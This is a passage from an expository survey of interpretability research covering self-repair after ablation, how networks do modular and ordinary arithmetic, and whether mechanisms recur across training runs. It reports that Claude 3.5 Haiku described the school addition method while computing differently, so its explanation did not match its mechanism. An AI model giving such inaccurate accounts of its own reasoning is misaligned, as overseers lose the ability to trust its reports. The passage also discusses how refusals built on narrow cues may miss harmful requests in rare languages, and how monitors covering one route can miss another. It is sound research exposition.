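This is about as close to an engineer's diagram as anyone had come for a language model, and it led to a correct prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, an extra mention of Mary should make it choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent. They admit that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

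They also checked whether they had missed any name movers by ablating all three they had found at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the output still fitted the grammar but no longer indicated which name to give. The right name's lead fell by only 5 per cent.

Other heads were now supplying the name. Wang and colleagues picked the eight with the largest effect and called them *backup name mover heads*. Before the ablation, four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured John. They guessed that the backups arose from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network at each step of training and could teach it to cope with missing parts.

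Even with the backup heads included, the diagram was incomplete. If the 26 heads were the whole mechanism, removing some of them should have had the same effect on the circuit alone as on the full model. It did when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups, such as all the name movers. But when they searched for sets that would expose a difference, they found some for which the circuit and the full model differed by up to 87 per cent of the original lead. Checking every combination is impossible, since 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples.

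### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a much larger model. They ran a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played professionally.

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. The *direct effect* is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer, replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and let the change spread through all later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that depend on it.

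Two changes in later layers explained this. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late layers of ordinary neurons, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two changes together reversed about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit.

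Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight-line relationship with the layer's direct effect accounted for 92 per cent of the variation. Almost all of the compensation there came from the late neuron layers, mainly because their opposition weakened, and hardly any came from another attention layer taking over.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy models. In both, the output is a signal plus whatever a later component adds, and ablating the signal doesn't change the output. In the first, which they call erasure, the later component always adds the exact negative of the signal, so the output is zero with or without the signal. In the second, which they call self-repair, the later component adds nothing while the signal is present and supplies a copy when it is missing, so the output always equals the original signal.

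DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for compensation, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. Nobody removes layers from a model in normal use, so it's puzzling that a model would learn to cope with their removal, which seems a wasteful use of weights. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself might occasionally break components, which would favor robustness.

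### Self-repair in ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in the general text that models train on, ablating one attention head at a time. In their main experiment, they ran Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million words and word fragments. They repeated the experiment on models of other sizes and families. They defined *self-repair* as a head's direct effect on a logit minus the amount the logit falls when the head is ablated. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

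Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of every model family they tested, but it was partial and very noisy. For the same head, self-repair could be close to zero on one word and more than make up for the head's removal on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain it.

One mechanism that Rushing and Nanda found to partly make up for a removed head is simple rescaling. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the running state by a measure of the state's size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, of which the head contributed 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the state by 2 per cent. The remaining 9.5 grows to about 9.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5,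 even though no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Another mechanism is the one McGrath and colleagues had seen in the late neuron layers. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net effect is 0.3x. Removing the early component also removes the later one's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this compensation to small sets of neurons, but the sets changed from prompt to prompt. In one test, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators in more than 16 per cent of cases.

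Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, the *iterative inference hypothesis*, in which the current state holds a rough guess at the next word and many layers each refine it. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the earliest one that does it also signals that the job is done. Removing that head removes the signal, so a later head does the job. As evidence, they report that the "backup" heads in GPT-2 sometimes move names in ordinary text, even when nothing has been ablated. When they gave the backup heads the running state that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to move names too. But the model didn't seem to make up for the loss of induction heads, so the hypothesis probably covers only some jobs.

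These results make ablation less reliable, but not useless. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they usually stand out even when other components partly compensate for their removal. Ablation is more likely to understate the importance of borderline components, and of components used in narrow tasks like the name task, where compensation can be nearly complete.

### A counterweight instead of a backup

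Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, some components always counteract the main signal, and an ablation removes what they were counteracting, so nothing switches on when a component is lost.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, and kept the pairs that the model judged correctly. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right verdict.

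They then varied the core's signal gradually, using a "dose" λ. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner. When the model reads the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the neuron at 6. A dose of −1 gives it the partner's value, 2. A dose of 0 puts it at the midpoint, 4, where it no longer helps to tell the two statements apart.

On this scale, setting a neuron's activation to zero, a common way of removing it, corresponds to a dose of −2. That pushes the model towards "false" harder than the false statement itself would, so the researcher has inserted a strong wrong signal instead of removing one. The dose also varies between pairs of statements. Using an average value instead of zero works better, but not perfectly. For one of the two main name movers in GPT-2 small, the average fell outside the range from −1 to +1 in 40 per cent of sentence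 pairs.

Next, they measured how much each later component helped the right verdict at each dose. They replaced the component's activation with the value it took for the partner statement, with the core shifted correspondingly, and recorded how much of the right verdict's lead disappeared. The result, E, is positive if the component was helping and negative if it was hurting. According to Ahmad and colleagues, it follows a simple law:

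E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. They call a component with a negative γ a *counterweight* and one with a positive γ a *relay*. For one neuron in Gemma, on false statements, they estimated *own* = −0.103 and γ = −0.727, which gives the following contributions.

| Dose λ | State of the core | E according to the law |
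|---|---|---|
| +1 | normal | −0.83 |
| +½ | weakened | −0.47 |
| 0 | no signal | −0.10 |
| −½ | partly reversed | +0.26 |
| −1 | fully reversed | +0.62 |

The measured values at the two ends were −0.72 and +0.61. The law suggests that the neuron pushed against the core throughout, which hurts while the core favours the right verdict and helps once the core favours the wrong one. At a dose of 0, there is almost nothing left for the neuron to push against. Someone who saw only the two end values might instead say that a harmful neuron had turned into a helpful backup.

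To find components to test, Ahmad and colleagues looked for neurons and other directions whose weights raise or lower the logits of words like "true", "false" and "fake". The core could influence 81 of them, and 68 of those responded to it reliably. Of the 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, though the ratio may reflect how the researchers chose the candidates. Later components also tended to respond more strongly when their weights were better aligned with the core's output, which suggests that the connection existed before anyone intervened.

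Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines using doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the components at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9 per cent of a component's range, and the lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the components respond gradually rather than switching when the signal fails. It is weaker evidence for a straight line, because the new doses lay between the old ones, where any smooth curve would fit fairly well. They report that a curve through the same three points fitted much better than the line. Beyond −1, the responses level off and the lines no longer fit.

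They also returned to the name task in GPT-2 small. They took two of the name movers as the core and tested the ten heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit that lie in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with a negative γ, and Wang and colleagues had labelled five of those seven as backups. Two other heads labelled as backups showed no measurable response. The tenth, a negative name mover, had a curved response, which became straight when the researchers controlled the other negative name mover along with the core.

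That other negative name mover had the strongest response, with a γ of −0.89, more than twice that of the other nine combined. Earlier work had found that it lowers the logit of whatever word the model is about to predict, and Wang and colleagues had already seen it do this to the right name in the intact model. So a large part of the compensation in the original example probably came from a head that nobody had called a backup.

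It is less clear that the "backup" heads were opposing anything. A negative γ shows that a component contributes more as the core's signal weakens, but a stand-in could do the same. Suppose a head has own = +0.1 and γ = −0.1. It contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.1 when the signal is gone, and 0.2 when the signal is reversed. This head is a counterweight by definition, but it never opposes the right answer at any of these doses, and it fills in exactly as much as is missing. The Gemma neuron's negative contribution in the intact model shows that it was opposing the right answer. The backup heads' responses were between a seventh and a fiftieth as strong as the leading head's, and the slope alone doesn't show whether these heads were opposing anything.

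The main experiments are also limited to one kind of question and one word of the answer, and the name task adds only ten heads in a small model. Leaving out the measurements from the intact model was enough to make two of the seven heads drop out and a head that the core cannot influence seem to respond.

Ahmad and colleagues estimate that the compensating components restored only 6 to 11 per cent of the lost verdict in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, though another of their calculations puts the figure for a single Gemma neuron at 17 to 25 per cent. Both estimates are far below the 70 per cent that McGrath and colleagues found after removing whole layers. Constant opposition is therefore a well-supported explanation for some self-repair, but other explanations remain possible, including rescaling and heads that actually take over the removed part's work.

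### What the word "backup" assumes

Wang and colleagues called eight heads backups to describe what the heads did after an ablation, but the word also suggests why the heads exist. A hospital's backup generator, which sits idle until the power fails, is there because somebody expected power cuts. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally, then found that part of the effect came from simple rescaling.

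The heads may have ordinary jobs and only look like backups on one task. Wang and colleagues note that training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, but that parts can easily look redundant when a researcher studies only a small part of what the model does. Two heads might be interchangeable in sentences about Mary and John but differ elsewhere. The purpose claim causes trouble here because a label based on one experiment has become an account of what a component is for.

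The choice of words matters in practice because redundancy and opposition call for different responses. Suppose a developer wants to remove a harmful behaviour, but ablating a component that seems related to it changes little. The table compares two possible reasons. In the first, either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, as in the OR gate. In the second, component A adds 1 to the strength of the behaviour, component B responds by subtracting 0.7, and the rest of the network adds 2.

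| Removed | A and B redundant | B opposes A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2.3 |
| A | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | 1 | 3.0 |
| A and B | 0 | 2.0 |

If the components are redundant, removing A gives no protection, and a monitor that covers only A can miss the harmful behaviour when it comes through B. The developer has to find every route, so a small effect from one ablation is weak evidence about safety. If B opposes A, there may be no hidden second route, but B is suppressing the behaviour. Deleting B, perhaps because it also seems related to the harmful behaviour, makes that behaviour stronger.

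Removing only A doesn't distinguish these cases, but also testing the removal of B alone and of both together does. Results in a real model would be messier, since McGrath and colleagues found that the same ablation both reduced opposition and led another layer to compensate, and the neurons that Rushing and Nanda studied varied with the prompt. A developer would have to repeat the test on many kinds of input, and might still miss a third component that the test didn't remove.

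## Do networks learn the algorithm an engineer would write?

A researcher can know which components matter for a task without knowing what procedure they carry out together. An engineer would choose one short procedure that works for every input. Training rewards only right answers, so a network could end up with that procedure, another neat one, or hundreds of partial rules that usually agree. Researchers have studied this mostly with arithmetic, board games and simple physics, where people already know a correct procedure to compare with the network's.

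### Addition on a clock face

The best-understood case is *modular addition*, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 makes 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a 113-hour clock. The network had one attention layer with four heads and one layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

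Regular waves in the weights suggested how. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. A 12-hour clock shows the idea with easier numbers. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 becomes 300 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine:

10: cos 300° = 0.5, sin 300° = −0.87
5: cos 150° = −0.87, sin 150° = 0.5

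Two formulas from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the total:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = −0.43 + 0.43 = 0
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network gives every hour c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between c and the total. The right answer scores 1, and its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.87. On a 113-hour clock the neighbours would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish them reliably from the right answer. The network therefore does the same calculation at several speeds and adds the scores. The table shows the effect of adding another hand that moves 150 degrees per hour.

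| Possible answer | 30° per hour | 150° per hour | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With two speeds, no wrong answer scores more than half as much as the right one. The trained network used five.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation and found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a formula made of sines and cosines at a single speed. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent and didn't change accuracy. Removing any of the five speeds from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five speeds lowered it by 70 per cent. These tests are more convincing than an ordinary ablation because they checked the explanation's predictions about both which parts were necessary and which could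 be removed.

This network learned a real algorithm, but not the one an engineer would write. An engineer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, without using trigonometry.

### Clock, Pizza or both

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and found that a small change to the network seemed to produce a different method, which they called the Pizza. They used a 59-hour clock and fixed the attention layer so that it always gave every position equal weight. The network still placed the numbers on circles, but seemed to average the two points instead of adding their angles.

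On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 2 lies near the rim, towards half past one. The point halfway between 10 and 5 lies near the centre, towards half past seven. Both are on the same line through the centre, and so is the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 3. The network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on. Ordinary neurons can do that with absolute values, whereas the Clock requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's.

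The Pizza fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 8 have the same midpoint as 3 and 9, although the first pair adds up to 10 and the second to 12. A 59-hour clock has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same trouble. The network compensated by running several copies, each with the numbers in a different order around its circle, so that pairs that were nearly opposite in one were closer together in another. With only one circle left in place, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right. With three it got 91.4 per cent, and with six it got all of them.

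Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between fixed and normal. The networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp point that depended on the network's width. Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict test, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the question of how those networks worked to later research.

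Two later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are not really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare what the networks do to a trick from number theory. Several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. In their account, the neurons at each speed narrow the answer to a set of candidates in a similar but less exact way, and the right answer is the one that the neurons at every speed support. They found this pattern in networks of several designs with up to four layers.

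In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined Zhong and colleagues' trained networks. They looked at all the neurons of one speed together and found the same flat disc of midpoints in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable on this measure. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

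Most of Nanda and colleagues' explanation still holds, including the circles, the handful of speeds and the waves in the output. The dispute is about the middle step, where the network combines the two numbers. Researchers still disagreed about that step more than two years after a paper described the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, even though the network has only one layer. Whether two networks use the same algorithm also depends on how detailed the description is. The Clock and the Pizza are the same if the description says only that the network combines several circles and picks the answer that best fits all of them.

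A mechanism can also look messy because researchers analysed it in the wrong way. Small networks learn to multiply on a clock face too, but earlier analyses found that they used waves of every speed, with no apparent pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from a type of wave analysis that suits addition. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of the same base and replaced by its exponent. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 3² makes 2 and 3³ makes 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which makes 5, as does 12. When the researchers relabelled the numbers this way, they found that the same networks used a few clear waves.

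### How language models do sums

The clock networks did only arithmetic, while a language model learns arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text, and its methods seem less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which range from about 6 to 70 billion weights. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and kept the problems that the models answered correctly.

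Researchers found that in Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of each layer, were enough for each of the four arithmetic operations. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. A program matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to a rule of this kind, though it accepted fairly loose matches.

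Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. For 226 − 68, one rule might support results from 150 to 180, another results from 140 to 165, and a third results that end in 8. Only the correct answer, 158, gets support from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*, meaning an unordered collection of rules of thumb. When they deleted all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems the rule applied to fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. This is what one would expect if each rule helps but others can partly make up for its loss.

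Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and about Llama3.1-8B. Using all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that the models represented a number as a point on a kind of helix, which combined the number's size with its position on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. They then ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the model's state for that number with the point on the helix for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's actual state. They concluded that the models add with a version of the Clock.

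The two accounts are more similar than they seem. A neuron that responds to a circle of 10 steps will tend to respond to numbers with a particular last digit, which looks like a rule about last digits. A circle of 2 steps gives a rule about odd and even numbers. The accounts differ mainly on whether these rules are parts of one method. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into the helix for the sum, which weakens their case. They also acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use at once.

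Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, used two methods side by side to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum from rough values, such as "about 40 plus about 60", and arrived at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer.

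This method is sound as long as the estimate is off by less than 5, though it isn't how children learn to add. If the estimate were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, so the answer would have the correct last digit but be wrong by exactly 10.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain addition this way in the texts that models train on. The model had learned both to add and to explain addition, but nothing in training forced its explanation to match its method. The explanation would have misled anyone who took it as evidence about the mechanism.

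### Special cases in a board game

The Othello model from the earlier discussion of features, which has eight layers and 25 million weights, is another example. It learned to predict legal moves from games of randomly chosen legal moves. It represents the board accurately, but in 2024 researchers found that it seemed to work out the position using a large collection of local rules. When a player placed a piece on square A4 while B4 and C4 were occupied, one rule marked B4, C4 and D4 as the other player's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. The move the model ranks highest is illegal only about once in 10,000 times. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model also contained a more compact algorithm.

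An ordinary program would replay the game one move at a time, for up to 60 moves, because each position depends on the one before. A network with eight layers can't carry out 60 steps in a row, so it has to do many things at once. An engineer with the same restriction would probably also write a long list of local checks. Fast adding circuits work like this. They test for each carry directly instead of waiting for it to arrive from the right. For example, there is a carry into the hundreds column if the tens digits add up to 10 or more, or if they add up to 9 and the ones digits add up to 10 or more. Each further column needs a longer rule. Someone who found these rules inside a network, without seeing the design, could easily mistake them for unrelated special cases, although one short recipe generates them all. Nobody has shown whether a short recipe also generates the Othello model's rules.

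Networks that play other games may also use more than rules of thumb. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report that the chess network Leela represents good future moves, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in some positions.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also make accurate predictions without representing the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on the movements of planets. The follow-up *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes these models as about the size of GPT-2 and trained on up to 20 billion tokens (units of input). They predicted the planets' paths very well.

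To find out what the models had learned, Vafa and colleagues gave them a small amount of data on a related task and watched how they extrapolated from it. In one test, the task was to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Under an inverse-square law, the force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. A model that had learned this law should need only a few examples to predict forces that obey it. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described a model's predicted forces, and the formula they found made no physical sense.

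The study shows that excellent predictions are weak evidence that a model has learned the law a physicist would use. It doesn't show that the models contained a pile of rules. The training task required only positions, which can be predicted well without forces. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them, and Kepler's description is neither messy nor wrong. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that did better on this kind of test did better when trained further on new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules. Whether a model has learned those rules therefore matters in practice, but only when the task changes.

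### Do messy mechanisms limit ability?

A model with a messy mechanism may still be very capable. Nikankin and colleagues come close to ruling this out when they suggest that improving models' mathematics may require fundamental changes to training and architecture. Models have since become far better at mathematics, and in 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs for problems that had been open for decades.

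This shows that it is risky to predict the limits of AI systems in general from how a few models do arithmetic. It doesn't contradict what Nikankin and colleagues found inside the four models, and their suggestion about training may even have been right, because developers have changed their training methods a good deal since 2024. It also doesn't prove that a collection of rules can do advanced mathematics, because the published mechanism studies mostly cover much smaller or older models, and the newest ones may work differently inside.

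The studies give reasons to doubt that networks with neater mechanisms perform better. The Pizza network got every sum right with six imperfect copies of one method. The Othello model's local rules rarely produce an illegal move. The kind of mechanism evidently didn't determine how well the language models added, either. Nikankin and colleagues describe a bag of heuristics in both GPT-J and Llama3-8B, but in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of its sums right, while Llama3.1-8B, a slightly newer version of Llama3-8B, got 98 per cent.

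Messy steps can also combine into a general procedure. Column addition needs only 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry. Someone who memorised these without knowing why they were true could add numbers of any length by writing down one column at a time. The models in the arithmetic studies had to answer at once, but a model that writes out its working can use many steps. But if each step is right 99 per cent of the time, a calculation of 100 steps is entirely right only 37 per cent of the time. Checking the work helps, and mathematics is unusual in that a computer program can check every step of a formal proof.

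### Unfamiliar inputs

Developers can test how a model behaves on familiar inputs, so many of the harder safety questions are about unfamiliar ones. A model that has learned a collection of rules can still handle some inputs it hasn't seen, because each rule covers a class of inputs and rules can combine in ways that never occurred in training. For example, a model with rules for last digits and rules for rough size can add two numbers that it never saw together. But it will probably fail where its rules stop applying. A rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with seven-digit numbers, whereas the column method works for those too.

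Even a clean algorithm only supports predictions about inputs that the network can feed into it correctly. Nanda and colleagues' network handled the pairs it hadn't seen, but they all came from the same 113-hour clock. The trigonometric formulas hold for a clock of any size, but the network implements them only for 113 hours. It has no way to represent the number 113, and would have to learn new weights to add on a 114-hour clock.

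The two kinds of mechanism probably fail in different ways. Anyone who understands the Pizza can predict that a single copy will have trouble with nearly opposite numbers. Errors from a pile of rules are harder to foresee. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable rules on average than the ones it got right, although they had expected that it might fail where too few rules applied. On the problems it got wrong, the rules gave the right answer slightly less support in total. Finding a model's mistakes therefore requires knowing how strongly each rule counts in each case, as well as which rules the model has.

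This affects how much a safety test can show. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 harmful requests. If the refusals all come from one general check for harm, the test is strong evidence that the model will refuse the next harmful request, even an oddly worded one. If they come from many narrow cues, such as particular words or a familiar format, the test mainly shows that the cues cover those 1,000 requests. A harmful request in a rare language might then trigger none of the cues, while the separate rules that let the model answer it could still work. The refusals look the same in both cases, so the developer has to vary the wording, language and format well beyond the original test to tell which case applies.

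## Would another training run, or another analyst, find the same mechanism?

Researchers usually study a network from one training run and publish one explanation of it. Another run might have produced a different mechanism, in which case the one they found depends on accidents of training. This dependence is called *contingency*. Another team might also study the same network and find a different explanation that passes all the same tests. This is a problem of *identifiability*, because the evidence doesn't single out one explanation.

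Contingency and identifiability are separate problems, but they are easy to confuse because both lead to papers that disagree. A hundred training runs could all produce the same mechanism, and many explanations could still fit it. Or each run could produce a different mechanism that is clear when examined. More training runs help with contingency, while tests that better distinguish between explanations help with identifiability.

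### Runs that differ only in the seed

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared text classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. All of them began as the same copy of BERT, an older language model from Google, and then learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The seed affected only the starting weights of a small new output layer and the order of the training examples.

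Such classifiers tend to get similar scores on ordinary test sentences, so Juneja and colleagues also tested them on sentences that expose shortcuts. "The dog scared the cat" doesn't imply "the cat scared the dog", but a classifier that relies only on shared words will predict that it does. Some of the classifiers made this mistake far more often than others.

They then mixed the weights of pairs of classifiers:

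mixed weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B)

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes gradually from B into A. Juneja and colleagues found that classifiers that relied on shared words mixed well with one another, as did classifiers that attended to sentence structure. Mixing one kind with the other raised the loss on ordinary sentences partway between the two. The classifiers therefore formed two clusters, and the same happened in a task about duplicate questions. Neither cluster had simply learned the right rule, since the one that attended to structure tended towards another shortcut. It assumed that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it, as if "if the dog barked, the cat ran" implied that the dog barked.

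A failed mixture is weak evidence by itself, because two networks can do the same computation with their neurons in a different order. Cluster membership is stronger evidence because it predicted mistakes on the special sentences, which Juneja and colleagues hadn't used to form the clusters.

One cluster might also have consisted of classifiers that would have joined the other with more training. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra, one of Juneja's co-authors, describes how the team checked this with copies of the classifiers saved during training. Some classifiers near the boundary moved to the better cluster. Those near the middle of either cluster became more firmly part of it, so more training would not have made all the classifiers alike. This is good evidence that different training runs can produce different mechanisms, especially since the classifiers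 had started from the same trained model, though it comes from narrow tasks and an old model.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT from scratch 25 times. They distinguish claims about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from claims about the procedure that produced it. Thousands of papers had discussed BERT, but most published results relied on a few released copies. The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new ones on most tasks, but it beat all of them at spotting duplicate questions and did worse than them at answering questions about a text. Small differences in the training set-up may explain some of this.

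A million test questions would give a very precise score for one model, but that model would still be only one sample from its training recipe. Sellam and colleagues therefore propose a statistical method that repeatedly resamples both the training runs and the test questions, so that the uncertainty estimate reflects both. Likewise, an ablation study would have to compare many runs with and without certain attention heads to show that removing them harms BERT models in general.

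*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes the main resource for newer models, a set of 50 training runs with ten at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was mostly stable across seeds, but in two of the ten runs at the largest size, the loss suddenly spiked and scores fell. Statistics of the weights in those two runs had diverged from those of the other runs long before the scores did.

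Models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. Two models that spread their answers evenly over four options would agree on 25 per cent of questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5 per cent.

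This doesn't show that the models had different mechanisms, because small models guess at many questions and a tiny difference can change a guess. Agreement doesn't show a shared mechanism either. Kappa was highest, at about 0.7, very early in training, when the models had learned little. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that they were all giving the same wrong default answers.

### Evidence that networks converge

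In the same 50 runs, networks of the same size also seem to have learned the same information on the same schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. At each size, the probes did about equally well whatever the seed and began to work at about the same point in training. But a probe shows only that information is present, not how the network computed it or whether the network uses it.

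Studies of circuits come closer to comparing mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. One followed the name-completion circuit through training in Pythia models of different sizes and found that the procedure stayed stable while the heads that carried it out changed. Another found, in several families of models, heads that turn an item into the next in its series, such as Monday into Tuesday. These findings support the repeatability claim for what the heads do but not for the particular heads involved, so the level of detail matters here, as it did for the Clock and the Pizza.

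The *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the bolder claim that as models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learned from images and another from text. The main evidence is that better models match more closely in which inputs they represent as similar. The measured match was still far from complete, and its meaning is open to dispute. Even if representations converged completely, the mechanisms might differ, because two models could both place "cat" near "dog" and far from "bridge" but use that arrangement in different computations.

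### One tiny network, thousands of explanations

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of networks. It uses networks small enough for a computer to list and test every candidate explanation.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still gave the right answers. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right.

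They next looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, which requires deciding when a neuron counts as "on". One neuron in another network of the same size shows how this can go wrong. It was most active when both inputs were 0, less active when one was 1, and least active when both were 1.

| Inputs | Activation | On, with a low cut-off | On, with a high cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
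| 0 and 0 | high | yes | yes |
| 0 and 1 | middle | yes | no |
| 1 and 0 | middle | yes | no |
| 1 and 1 | low | no | no |
| Apparent job | | detects "not both" | detects "neither" |

Both labels fit the neuron perfectly, and the labels of later neurons can be adjusted to suit either. In the main example, the perfect circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

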